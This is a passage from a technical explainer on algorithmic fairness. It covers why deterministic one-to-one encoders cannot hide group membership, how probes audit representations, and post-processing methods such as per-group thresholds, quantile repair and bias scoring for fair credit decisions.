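Suppose that every layer is deterministic and one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem says that, at every layer,

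$$I(Z^{i}; A) = I(X; A).$$

The representation then contains exactly as much information about the group, $I(Z; A)$, as the original features do, whatever fairness penalty the developer used in training. Gupta and colleagues proved that a small $I(Z; A)$ limits the parity gap of any decision based on the representation, but an encoder like this can't reduce $I(Z; A)$ below its value for the original features.

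The proof uses the fact that a one-to-one network is reversible, so $X$ can be recovered from $Z$. The two therefore have the same entropy (a measure of uncertainty), $H(Z) = H(X)$, and likewise $H(Z, A) = H(X, A)$. Since $I(X; A) = H(X) + H(A) - H(X, A)$, it follows that $I(Z; A) = I(X; A)$. This argument suits data with a limited number of possible values. For continuous data, *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) proves the same conclusion for any continuous one-to-one function.

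The total variation distance $d$ doesn't change either. If a set of features best separates the groups, the corresponding representations separate them equally well. A later user of $Z$ can therefore create the same parity gap as a user of $X$.

For example, suppose the features are age in whole years, which has the same distribution in both groups, and a second feature $x_2$ that is 0 for everyone in group 0 and 1 for everyone in group 1. After training, the encoder computes

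$$Z = \text{age} + 0.001\, x_2.$$

A 34-year-old gets 34.000 in group 0 and 34.001 in group 1, so the third decimal of $Z$ reveals everyone's group. But the weight on $x_2$ is almost zero. A chart of $Z$ would look the same for both groups, and a logistic regression on $Z$ would almost certainly miss the difference.

### Where the theorem applies

Cerrato and colleagues write that the result holds even when a layer has fewer outputs than inputs. In the example, which has two inputs and one output, it holds only because ages are whole numbers. If the first feature were instead continuous and spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, $Z$ would lie between 0 and 1 in group 0 and between 0.001 and 1.001 in group 1. Only a thousandth of each group would have a value that the other group can't, so $d$ would fall from 1 to 0.001. The encoder would still be deterministic, but it would remove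 nearly all the information about the group.

This holds generally. No continuous function can map a region of space one-to-one into a space with fewer dimensions, by a classical theorem of topology. So when features vary continuously, an encoder with fewer outputs than inputs always gives some different people the same $Z$. Training can in principle merge people in a way that removes group membership from $Z$.

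The theorem applies better to data such as Adult, where most features are categories or whole numbers. Geiger (2020) explains in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that most networks map a finite dataset one-to-one for almost all weights. This doesn't mean a probe will work on new people. If no two people in a sample have the same features, a lookup table can match each $Z$ to the right group, but the table is useless for anyone outside the sample.

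The theorem also assumes that the encoder doesn't take $A$ as input. It therefore doesn't apply to ranking incomes within each group, because a woman and a man with different incomes can have the same rank. It doesn't apply to the group-specific flows of Balunović and colleagues for the same reason.

Finally, the theorem assumes infinite precision. The sigmoid, a common activation function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and is one-to-one in theory. But a computer that uses 32-bit numbers returns exactly 1 for every input above about 17, so inputs of 20 and 30 give the same output.

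### Ways to lose information

One way to avoid the theorem is to use an activation function that isn't one-to-one. The most common is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that a ReLU layer needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs to be one-to-one, and encoders usually have fewer outputs than inputs. But a network that can lose group information won't necessarily do so. When Cerrato and colleagues used ReLU in an adversarial method, the probes predicted group membership about equally well no matter how heavily fairness was weighted in training.

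Coarse quantization, which rounds $Z$ to a small number of possible values, is more direct. In the age example, rounding to whole numbers turns 34.001 into 34 and completely removes the information about group membership.

Random noise can also make the difference of 0.001 hard to detect. If the encoder adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to $Z$, even the best adversary has a balanced accuracy of only 50.2%. *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) combines noise with quantization. Each output of a layer is a random bit, and the network computes the probability that it is 1. Because the bits can take only a limited number of combinations, the method can calculate their mutual information with $A$ and penalise it in training.

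Without noise or quantization, an estimate of mutual information can fall even though the true value doesn't. A common method divides $Z$ into bins and counts the people from each group in each bin. With bins one year wide, the estimate in the age example would be zero. Geiger argues that such estimates often reflect how closely the network clusters people, not how much information it has lost.

Adding noise hides group membership only if nobody can average the noise away. In *FairNVT*, Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) trained an image model to recognise smiles. Its representation has one part trained for this task and another that contains gender, and the system adds noise to the second part. With a single noisy copy, a probe predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of 51.7%. Averaging the noisy part over 5 copies raised this to 62.0%, and over 50 copies to 92.3%. The developer should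 therefore draw the noise once per person and store the result, as with drawn prototypes.

Noise also makes a meaningful audit possible. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020) proved in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* that for a one-to-one encoder, no audit of a finite sample can work for every possible population. Suppose $Z$ falls into a million equally common slices, each containing people from only one group, with the groups spread across the slices in no pattern. An auditor with data on 10,000 people has seen at most 1% of the slices and can guess a new person's group with an accuracy of about 50.5%. But somebody who knew which group was in each slice could lend to one group and refuse the other.

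Now suppose the encoder adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number in $Z$, and the length of $Z$ before the noise never exceeds $c$. Gitiaux and Rangwala show that a suitable audit then underestimates the largest possible parity gap by an average of at most

$$2\,e^{c^2/(2\sigma^2)}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_0}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}\right),$$

where $n_a$ is the number of people from group $a$ in the sample. With 10,000 people per group, this is about 7 percentage points if $\sigma = c$ and 30 points if $\sigma = c/2$. If $\sigma = c/3$, it exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing. The noise has to be nearly as large as the representation itself, although Gitiaux and Rangwala didn't find strong evidence that it made the trade-off between accuracy and fairness much worse.

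### Eight methods and six datasets

Cerrato and colleagues tested whether the distinction matters in practice. They used Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a bank marketing dataset, and newer census data from Alaska and Hawaii. They chose these two states because automated probes predicted race from the original features much better than linear models did, which suggested that race would be hard to hide.

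For each method and dataset, they randomly split the data 15 times. On each split, they tried 100 settings and kept the one that predicted $Y$ best without a fairness penalty. They then retrained the model with 11 fairness weights from 0 to 1 and took the output of its second-to-last layer as $Z$. In total, they fitted about 225,000 models.

They probed each $Z$ with automated machine learning, software that tries many kinds of classifier and tunes their settings. They trained it to predict $A$ and tested it on people it had not seen. This took another 110,000 fits.

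| Method | How it computes $Z$ | Probes at high weights on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastically quantized network | Random bits | Near chance |
| The same without randomness | Deterministic, quantized | Near chance |
| Louizos and colleagues | Random draw | Near chance |
| Moyer and colleagues | Random draw | Near chance |
| Adversarial classifier | Deterministic | Often well above chance |
| Normalizing flow with one variable set to zero | Deterministic | Often well above chance |
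| Network with a maximum mean discrepancy penalty | Deterministic | Often well above chance |
| Zemel and colleagues | Deterministic in this software | Often well above chance |

The quantized network without randomness is the most informative case. It is deterministic but still hid the group, so randomness isn't essential.

The theorem can't explain all four failures. The normalizing flow isn't one-to-one, because it collects information about the group in one variable and then sets that variable to zero, yet it leaked group membership on every dataset. The training must have failed to move all the information into that variable.

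For the 2013 method, Cerrato and colleagues used the AI Fairness 360 version, which outputs each person's prototype probabilities $M$ instead of drawing a prototype. Their experiment therefore doesn't test whether a drawn prototype reveals group membership. The probabilities themselves can reveal it even when their averages match across groups, as the two-prototype counterexample shows.

*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also reports that a plain logistic regression could still recover attributes after adversarial training, though usually less accurately as the weight on the adversary increased.

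Cerrato and colleagues also measured how fair the methods' decisions were, using the average parity gap over 100 thresholds. By this measure, the eight methods were about equally fair at similar accuracy, and giving fairness more weight reduced the gap for most of them. The main exception was the adversarial classifier on COMPAS, which did better than the others even though its representation still revealed race.

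### How a leaky representation can produce fair scores

These findings are compatible because the probes test the most that anyone could learn about the group from $Z$, while the parity gap depends on how one particular predictor uses $Z$. A predictor can produce fair scores by ignoring the group information in $Z$, as in the earlier example of a $Z$ that contains sex and an income rank.

*FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. The method divides $Z$ into a part that absorbs information about the group and a part for prediction, and the final predictor receives only the second. One of the models predicts whether a dataset of celebrity photographs labels a person as attractive. A neural network probe found gender in the prediction part with 94.5% balanced accuracy, yet the parity gap in the model's decisions was only 18.3 points, compared with 52.8 after ordinary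 training. A linear probe still reached 88.2%, so the final predictor, which is also linear, could have used much of this information. But it was trained to predict attractiveness, not gender, and its decisions differed by gender far less than they could have. When Shkabrii and colleagues retrained the model with a non-linear final predictor, which can use some information that a linear one can't, the gap rose to 23.1 points.

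A later user of this representation has no reason to keep the parity gap small. A classifier can predict group membership from it with a balanced accuracy of 94.5%, so that user could create a gap of at least $2 \times 0.945 - 1 = 0.89$, or 89 percentage points.

Cerrato and colleagues suggest a weak predictor as another possible explanation. In the earlier example with base rates of 35% and 65%, a model that selects 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group has a parity gap of 18 points. A weaker model that selects 55% of repayers and 45% of defaulters has a gap of only 3 points, so it looks fairer even though no information about group membership has been hidden. Cerrato and colleagues didn't test how much of their result this explains. An auditor can check for this effect by comparing parity gaps only between models with similar accuracy.

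The choice of probe can hide the problem too. Shkabrii and colleagues compared nine training methods on Adult, with these results for three of them:

| Training | Balanced accuracy, linear probe | Balanced accuracy, neural network probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.7% | 79.1% |
| Adversarial | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| FairSplit | 60.5% | 78.5% |

FairSplit seems to hide much of the information about sex from the linear probe, but with the neural network probe, all nine methods are within 2.1 points of each other, and none hides sex noticeably better than ordinary training. Some of the nine are designed only to make predictions fair, so for them this isn't a failure. But it does show that a linear probe is weak evidence that group membership is gone. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, reports that a linear probe's AUROC for a protected attribute fell to 0.542, but a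 stronger probe might still detect the attribute.

### Comparing representations with recommendations

*Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (Vassøy, Kille and Langseth, 2026) compares fairness in the representations and the recommendations of systems that recommend films. These systems compute a representation of each user from the films they liked, then list other films. Vassøy and colleagues trained classifiers to guess a user's gender or age group from the representation, and others to guess it from the top 40 recommendations. They used synthetic data and MovieLens, a dataset with about 6,000 users and 3,500 films.

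On MovieLens, classifiers predicted gender and age from the recommendations about as well as chance (an AUROC near 0.5), but still reached an AUROC of about 0.6 from the representation. An AUROC of 0.6 matters to anyone who shares the representation because it means that, at some threshold, the classifier selects at least 10.6 percentage points more of one group than of the other.

The representation test was also a poor way to compare methods. Two methods with the same AUROC for the representation could differ substantially in how much their recommendations revealed about gender or age, and which one did better depended on the dataset. Vassøy and colleagues conclude that the test gives at best an upper limit on how much gender or age can influence recommendations, and that researchers should test the recommendations as well.

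Even the upper limit is uncertain, because they tested the representations with logistic regression, which can miss non-linear information. They tested the recommendations with a neural network classifier, which in simple trials often did no better than chance on lists where a plain average could have reached an AUROC of about 0.6. Some of the difference between representations and recommendations may therefore come from weak classifiers. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on this, since the same $Z$ can always feed both a fair and an unfair predictor.

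### What an auditor should measure

If a lender uses one model and shares only its scores, an auditor doesn't need to examine $Z$. The auditor should collect scores and group membership for a new sample of applicants, compare the two groups' score distributions, and report the average and largest gaps in selection rates over all thresholds. For equalized odds, the auditor also needs repayment outcomes and should compare the groups separately among repayers and defaulters. Small samples can show a gap by chance. With 1,000 people per group, the largest gap exceeds 6 percentage points in about 5% of samples even when the two distributions are identical. Once the two groups' scores have the same distribution, removing more information from $Z$ can't improve parity and may reduce accuracy.

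If the developer shares $Z$ with others, the auditor has to look for the worst use a recipient could make of it. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) does this by training an adversary to predict $A$ from $Z$ and measuring the parity gap of its predictions. An auditor should try several kinds of non-linear probe, tune each one, and give it everything a recipient would have, including $Z$ at full precision and any repeated noisy draws.

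A probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to fairness. Vassøy and colleagues suspect that some published AUROCs of 0.5 come from testing on users the encoder was trained on, or from probes that memorised their own training data and guessed at random on new users. The auditor should therefore test on people who appeared in neither the encoder's nor the probe's training data. It also helps to check that the same probe can find a known leak, such as the one in the age example. Cerrato and colleagues recommend testing methods on data whose distribution is known, and suggest particle physics as a source.

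Even the strongest probes give only a lower limit on the possible gap. If the best probe has a balanced accuracy of $b$, that limit is $2b - 1$. An upper limit requires a certificate like the one for FARE's finite cells, or enough noise for Gitiaux and Rangwala's bound to be useful. These limits apply only to the population the auditor sampled. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no useful representation designed in advance can guarantee parity for every population, so a developer who shares $Z$ with a lender in another region needs a new audit there.

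## How can a finished score be made fair after training?

Developers can also adjust the decision thresholds or the scores without retraining the model. The simplest way is to give each group its own threshold, but a lender then has to recalculate the thresholds whenever its lending policy changes. A more general way is to replace the scores with new ones that have the same distribution in both groups. This achieves demographic parity at every threshold without a learned representation.

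### A separate threshold for each group

To satisfy demographic parity, the lender picks a share $q$ of applicants to select, then sets each group's threshold so that exactly a share $q$ of its members score above it. A lender who wants to maximise profit repeats this for different values of $q$ and keeps the most profitable one.

Hardt and colleagues applied this to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. The outcome was whether a person left some debt unpaid for at least 90 days over the following 18 to 24 months. With one threshold for everybody, Black people who would not default qualified for loans much less often than white people who would not. Thresholds chosen for demographic parity reversed this disadvantage. The thresholds for equal opportunity, which equalise only true positive rates, lay between those of the other two policies.

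Each set of thresholds works for only one selection rate. Consider again the eight applicants whose scores are 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 in group 0, and 0.10, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.90 in group 1. These thresholds give parity:

| Share selected in each group | Threshold for group 0 | Threshold for group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.57 | 0.85 |

The lender can't get from one row to the next by shifting both thresholds equally, because Group 1 needs the lower threshold in the first row and the higher one in the last. Adding a constant to each group's scores has the same limitation, which is why it widened the average gap on two of Jiang and colleagues' datasets.

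### Randomizing between two thresholds

Equalized odds is harder because the lender has to match two rates across the groups but can adjust only one threshold per group. Each threshold gives one point on the group's ROC curve, and the two groups' curves may meet only at the ends, where the lender selects nobody or everybody.

Hardt and colleagues solve this with two thresholds per group. People who score above both thresholds get a loan, those below both are refused, and those in between get a loan with a fixed probability. The lender can choose this probability to reach any point on the straight line between the two thresholds on the group's ROC curve.

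Take the 200 invented applicants from the start, who all score either 0.8 or 0.2. If the lender selects everyone with 0.8, the true and false positive rates are both higher in group 1. The following rule equalises them:

- In group 0, everyone with a score of 0.8 gets a loan, and each person with 0.2 gets one with a probability of 26%.
- In group 1, each person with a score of 0.8 gets a loan with a probability of 74%, and nobody with 0.2 gets one.

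The true positive rate is now 68% and the false positive rate 32% in both groups. Expected accuracy falls from 80% to 68%.

In general, both groups can reach any pair of rates that lies below both ROC curves and above the diagonal. The best of these pairs form a new curve, which follows the lower of the two groups' curves at each false positive rate. The group for which the model predicts less accurately therefore limits the results for everyone. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives the lender a reason to collect better data about that group. If the cost of a default changes, the lender moves to another point on the new curve and must recompute the thresholds and probabilities.

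The lottery can also treat individuals oddly. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, computed such a rule for the same credit data, with scores from 0 to 100. White applicants with scores of 49.5 and 25 both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the one with 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the applicant with 25.

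Small and colleagues replace the fixed probability with a curve that rises smoothly from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one. Depending on the curve, the applicant who scores 49.5 is then 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one who scores 25. Accuracy and the remaining gap in equalized odds hardly changed.

### Giving equal ranks equal scores

To get parity at every threshold, a developer can change the scores so that people with the same rank in their own groups get the same score. Let $f(x,a)$ be the model's score for a person with features $x$ in group $a$, and let $p_b$ be group $b$'s share of the population. As before, $F_a(r)$ is the share of group $a$ with a score of at most $r$. The quantile function $Q_b(u)$ does the reverse, and gives the score at rank $u$ in group $b$. The new score is

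$$g(x,a) = \sum_b p_b\, Q_b\big(F_a(f(x,a))\big).$$

The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the person's rank within their own group.
2. Look up the score at that rank in every group.
3. Average these scores, weighting each by the group's share of the population.

Suppose two groups of equal size have the scores below.

| Rank within group | Score in group 0 | Score in group 1 | New score in both groups |
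|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

A person in group 0 with a score of 0.6 has a rank of 75%. The score at that rank is 0.6 in group 0 and 0.8 in group 1, so the new score is the average, 0.7. A person in group 1 with a score of 0.6 has a rank of only 50% and gets a new score of 0.5. The order within each group stays the same, but these two people, who were tied before, are now 0.2 apart.

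If there are no ties, ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1 in every group. Since $g$ depends only on rank and is the same function for everyone, it has the same distribution in each group. The new score is therefore independent of $A$, as is a score computed from a perfectly fair representation, so both methods can achieve threshold invariance. Post-processing is easier in one respect, because the developer has to match distributions of a single number rather than of a long list of numbers. But it makes only this score independent of the group, and the features still contain as much information about the group as before.

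Jiang and colleagues tested the method on real data, using a version that sorts each group's scores into 100 quantile bins. On the Adult dataset, with four groups defined by race and sex, the average gap summed over all pairs of groups fell from 0.81 to 0.04. On the bank marketing data, with five age groups, it fell from 0.61 to 0.06.

A new score for each applicant can replace the table of group thresholds. For the eight applicants, the new scores are 0.25, 0.325, 0.675 and 0.75 in both groups, so shared thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 select 75%, 50% and 25% of each group.

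If the original scores are calibrated in both groups, a lender can keep the usual threshold. Suppose lending is profitable when the probability of repayment is above 0.6. Under parity, a lender with two equally large groups has to accept applicants in pairs, one from each group at the same rank. A pair is worth accepting if its average probability of repayment, which is the new score, is above 0.6. In the worked example, the lender accepts the pairs with new scores of 0.7 and 0.9. This rule earns at least as much as any other that satisfies parity and uses only the scores and group membership.

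### Two ways to measure the smallest change

The weighted average in the formula comes from minimising squared changes. At each rank, both groups have to end up with a common score $m$, and

$$p_0\,(Q_0 - m)^2 + p_1\,(Q_1 - m)^2$$

is smallest when $m = p_0 Q_0 + p_1 Q_1$. The resulting distribution is the Wasserstein barycenter for squared distances. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, proved that $g$ has the lowest mean squared error of any prediction that satisfies parity at every threshold. The proof assumes that $f$ is the best possible prediction from the features and the group, and that its scores vary continuously within each group.

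Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the formula with salaries. Suppose a quarter of candidates belong to a minority group, and the market pays 40,000 dollars to a minority candidate and 60,000 to a majority candidate of the same rank. The formula gives both 55,000. They point out that an employer who hires this pair pays more than before, in this case 10,000 dollars more. But the total across all candidates doesn't change, because there are three majority candidates for every minority candidate. One salary of 40,000 and three of 60,000 add up to 220,000, as do four of 55,000.

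Jiang and colleagues instead minimise the number of decisions that change. Averaged over all thresholds, the share of decisions that change equals the average distance that scores move. The best target at each rank is therefore a weighted median of the groups' scores rather than a weighted average. With two groups of unequal size, the larger group's scores stay the same and the smaller group's scores move to match them at each rank.

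The two targets are easy to compare if group 1 in the worked example makes up 75% of the population:

| Common target | Change in group 0 | Change in group 1 | Mean squared change | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | +0.15 | −0.05 | 0.0075 | 7.5% |
| Group 1's original scores | +0.20 | 0 | 0.0100 | 5.0% |

Both targets give exact parity. A bank that sets interest rates from the score might prefer the weighted average because it avoids large changes, while a lender who only says yes or no might prefer the target that changes fewer decisions. When the groups are the same size, every target between the two groups' scores changes the same number of decisions, so the weighted average is among the best by both measures.

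### Tied scores

The rank formula can fail when many people have the same score, which is common with decision trees and other simple models. Among the 200 invented applicants, 75 people in group 0 and 25 in group 1 score 0.2, and everyone else scores 0.8. The formula ranks all 75 low scorers in group 0 at 75% and raises their score to 0.5. It ranks the 25 low scorers in group 1 at 25% and leaves their score at 0.2. Everyone with 0.8 keeps that score. At a threshold of 0.6, the lender still selects 25% of group 0 and 75% of group 1.

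Chzhen and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random number to every score before ranking, for example between −0.00001 and 0.00001. The low scorers in group 0 then have random ranks between 0 and 75%. On average, 25 of them keep 0.2 and 50 get 0.5, while the 25 high scorers keep 0.8. In group 1, the 25 low scorers keep 0.2, and of the 75 high scorers, 50 get 0.5 and 25 keep 0.8, so the two groups' distributions now match.

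The noise is too small to reorder people whose scores clearly differ, but it puts people with the same score in random order. As with randomly drawn prototypes, the developer should draw each person's noise once and store it.

### Estimation errors in small groups

The developer has to estimate $F_a$ and $Q_b$ from a sample. The sample needs features and group membership but no outcomes, so a lender can use recent applicants whose loans have not yet come due. Chzhen and colleagues split each group's sample in half and use one half to estimate ranks and the other to estimate quantiles. Errors in the ranks create a gap between the groups, whereas errors in the quantiles change the target that both groups share, so they can reduce accuracy but don't create a gap.

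If the smaller group's sample contains $N$ people, the largest gap over all thresholds is on average at most

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{N+1}}.$$

This holds for any model, however inaccurate, and any distribution of features. It is also very conservative. For two groups with large samples of equal size, the average is about $1.7/\sqrt{N}$.

| People sampled per group | Guaranteed limit on average | Typical largest gap |
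|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 points | 17 points |
| 1,000 | 19 points | 5.5 points |
| 10,000 | 6 points | 1.7 points |

A large sample from one group can't make up for a small sample from the other. The problem gets worse when a developer wants parity across combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together, because each combination contains fewer people.

Chzhen and colleagues also prove a much tighter limit of $2/(N+2)$, which is about 2 points for a sample of 100. But this limit applies to the difference between the groups after each group's results are averaged over all the samples the developer might have drawn, so errors in opposite directions cancel. A lender who estimates the ranks once and uses them for years keeps the errors of that one sample.

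Small test sets also make the results hard to check. On data about 649 Portuguese school pupils, Chzhen and colleagues report that post-processing reduced the largest gap between girls and boys in a random forest's predictions from 0.45 to 0.02. The test set had only about 195 pupils, and with so few, the gap would typically be about 0.12 even if the underlying distributions for girls and boys were identical. The reported gap is therefore too small to be good evidence of how fair the scores would be for new pupils. A drop from 0.45 to 0.08 on data about 1,994 US communities is more believable.

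### Moving scores part of the way

A developer who doesn't want full parity can stop partway. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric Repair for Fair Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, combine the original score $f$ with the fully repaired score $g$:

$$f_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,f + \lambda\, g.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores in the worked example become 0.25, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85 in group 0, and 0.35, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 in group 1. Each score moves half as far as under full repair, and the average parity gap falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't require retraining the model.

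Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues state that no other method achieves the same average gap with less average movement, but this is false when the groups differ in size. In the example with 25% and 75% shares, full repair moves scores by 0.075 on average, while moving only the smaller group achieves the same parity with an average movement of 0.05. The claim does hold if both the gap and the movement are measured as squared distances.

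Partial repair is also useful for other fairness criteria. In the credit data, a single threshold put Black people who would repay at a disadvantage, and demographic parity reversed that disadvantage, so a policy in between can come close to equal true positive rates. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues choose the $\lambda$ that minimises the average gap in true positive rates over all thresholds, or a combined measure for equalized odds. They prove that both measures are convex functions of $\lambda$, so a simple search finds the best value. Unlike full repair, choosing $\lambda$ this way requires data on people whose outcomes are known.

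For a logistic regression on newer US census data, with race as the protected attribute, the best $\lambda$ for true positive rates was about 0.73. It cut the average gap from 0.219 to 0.025 and the largest from 0.430 to 0.068. The best $\lambda$ for equalized odds was about 0.75. But a single $\lambda$ can't close the gap at every threshold, and sometimes it barely helps. For a support vector machine on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, the measure for equalized odds fell only from 0.035 to 0.032, and the largest gap did not shrink.

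### Matching the whole ROC curve

Ranking can give demographic parity at every threshold, but it can't give equalized odds in the same way. For that, the developer would have to rank each future repayer among the repayers in the same group, and nobody knows yet who will repay.

Hardt and colleagues describe an easy case, in which both groups have the same ROC curve but reach each point on it at different thresholds. For example, repayers and defaulters in group 1 might both score exactly 0.2 higher than their counterparts in group 0. Subtracting 0.2 from every score in group 1 then gives equalized odds at every threshold, without a lottery.

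When the curves differ, the developer has to lower the better one. Vummintala, Das and Gujar, in *FROC*, a paper from the AAAI 2025 conference, do this for all thresholds at once, so that a lender doesn't have to repeat the correction each time the threshold moves. They call the goal $\epsilon$-equalized ROC. It requires

$$|\mathrm{TPR}_0(t) - \mathrm{TPR}_1(t)| + |\mathrm{FPR}_0(t) - \mathrm{FPR}_1(t)| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } t,$$

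where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With $\epsilon = 0$, this is threshold-invariant equalized odds.

The method changes only the group with the upper curve. At each of many thresholds, it compares the two groups' pairs of rates and moves the upper group's pair to the edge of the diamond-shaped permitted area. The new point is where the upper curve crosses that edge or, if they don't cross, the diamond's top or left corner, whichever removes less area under the curve.

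Suppose that at some threshold both groups have a false positive rate of 20%, and the true positive rates are 60% and 75%. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the method could lower the second group's true positive rate to 65% and keep its false positive rate at 20%. The lender would keep the model's decision for a random 82% or so of that group, approve about 4% regardless of score and refuse the rest.

Vummintala and colleagues prove that this method loses as little AUROC as possible under certain conditions. For example, the ROC curves must consist of straight segments, and the two groups' points at neighbouring thresholds must not be too misaligned. If these conditions fail, the result still satisfies the fairness limit but may lose more AUROC than necessary. The method assumes that one group's curve is mostly above the other's, so they leave curves that cross to future work. For a logistic regression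 on Adult, the largest difference between men's and women's curves was 0.08. Reducing it to 0.05 lowered accuracy by less than 0.1%, but this was a modest test because the curves were already close.

### Post-processing without reading the protected attribute

All the methods so far are attribute-aware, meaning they use each applicant's group, which some lenders don't know or aren't allowed to use. Rescaling everyone's scores with the same increasing function wouldn't help, because it keeps applicants in the same order and only changes the threshold values. Attribute-blind methods therefore use the features to estimate how likely each person is to belong to each group.

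Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, use these estimates to decide which of the model's decisions to reverse. For demographic parity, they give each person a bias score,

$$s(x) = \frac{(2\hat y - 1)\left[\dfrac{P(A=0 \mid x)}{P(A=0)} - \dfrac{P(A=1 \mid x)}{P(A=1)}\right]}{2\,P(Y = \hat y \mid x) - 1},$$

where $\hat y$ is the original decision at a threshold of 0.5. The numerator measures how much reversing the decision would reduce the parity gap, if group 0 is the group with more loans. The denominator measures how much accuracy it would cost. The lender reverses every decision with a bias score above a cut-off $c$.

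Suppose the groups are equally large and $c = 5$:

| Probability of repayment | Probability of belonging to group 0 | Original decision | Bias score | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 80% | Loan | 12 | Refusal |
| 90% | 80% | Loan | 1.5 | Loan |
| 45% | 20% | Refusal | 12 | Loan |

The method reverses close decisions first because doing so reduces accuracy the least. Chen and colleagues prove that if the probabilities are exact, no other rule based on the features is more accurate at the same parity gap. If the group can be determined with certainty from the features, the method applies a separate threshold to each group.

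Equalized odds requires two bias scores, one for each outcome. The lender reverses a decision if a weighted sum of the two scores exceeds 1. Tightening the limit on unfairness can restore some decisions that a looser limit reversed, so no single number ranks people by how unfair their original decisions were.

The lender chooses $c$ on a validation sample with known outcomes and group membership. Errors in the estimated probabilities therefore mainly reduce accuracy, while a small validation sample can leave a larger gap than intended. Both problems appeared in the COMPAS data, where Chen and colleagues had only 5,278 people, including 1,056 for validation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the gap on new people was often well above the chosen limit. The post-processing method of Jiang and colleagues, which uses race as an input, did better.

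Bias scores correct decisions at only one threshold. If the lender raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the original decisions and the penalty for reversing them change, so the lender has to compute new bias scores and a new cut-off.

Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019), in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification*, change the whole score instead. Their method works with or without group membership, and finds the scores closest to the originals, as measured by log-loss, whose group means differ by no more than a chosen amount. If $r$ is the original score, the new score is

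$$r' = \frac{1 + \mu - \sqrt{(1+\mu)^2 - 4r\mu}}{2\mu},$$

or simply $r$ when $\mu = 0$. For two groups of equal size, $\mu = \lambda\,\big(2P(A=0 \mid x) - 1\big)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. If group 0 has the higher mean score and $\lambda = 1$, an applicant with a score of 0.5 and a 75% probability of belonging to group 0 gets a new score of 0.38. An applicant with the same score and a 25% probability gets 0.62.

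A lender can use the resulting score with any threshold, but the method controls only the group means. It would leave the eight applicants' scores unchanged because both groups already have the same mean.

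## How much accuracy must any method give up?

When base rates differ between groups, a lender that satisfies demographic parity has to make some mistakes, even if it knows exactly who will repay. This sets a lower limit on the errors of every method, whether it uses a learned representation or post-processing. For methods that use group membership, the exact minimum is known, and post-processing reaches it if the original scores are perfect. Real scores are not perfect, so other methods could do better than post-processing.

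### Unequal base rates force errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under demographic parity

$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|,$$

where $e_a$ is the error rate in group $a$, the share of its members for whom the decision differs from the outcome.

The proof is short. Let $s_a$ be the selection rate in group $a$. If a lender selects more people than will repay, the surplus must consist of defaulters. If it selects fewer, it must refuse some repayers. More exactly, $s_a - \pi_a$ equals the share of the group selected by mistake minus the share refused by mistake, while $e_a$ is the sum of these two shares. So $|s_a - \pi_a| \le e_a$. Under parity, both groups have the same selection rate $s$, and therefore

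$$|\pi_0 - \pi_1| \le |\pi_0 - s| + |s - \pi_1| \le e_0 + e_1.$$

Suppose 30% of group 0 and 10% of group 1 will repay, and the lender knows who they are. Its errors then depend only on the selection rate:

| Selected in each group | Error rate, group 0 | Error rate, group 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

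The sum never falls below 20%, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more.

Allowing a parity gap lowers the minimum sum of the groups' error rates by the size of the gap. With a gap of 5 percentage points, the error rates in this example must sum to at least 15%. For a learned representation, the gap can't exceed $d$, the total variation distance between the groups' representations, so the sum is at least $|\pi_0 - \pi_1| - d$. Certifying that $d$ is small therefore also guarantees some errors when the base rates differ by more than $d$.

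*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) proves a similar result for numerical outcomes such as salaries, using the difference between the groups' average outcomes instead of the difference in base rates.

### Why the limit can mislead

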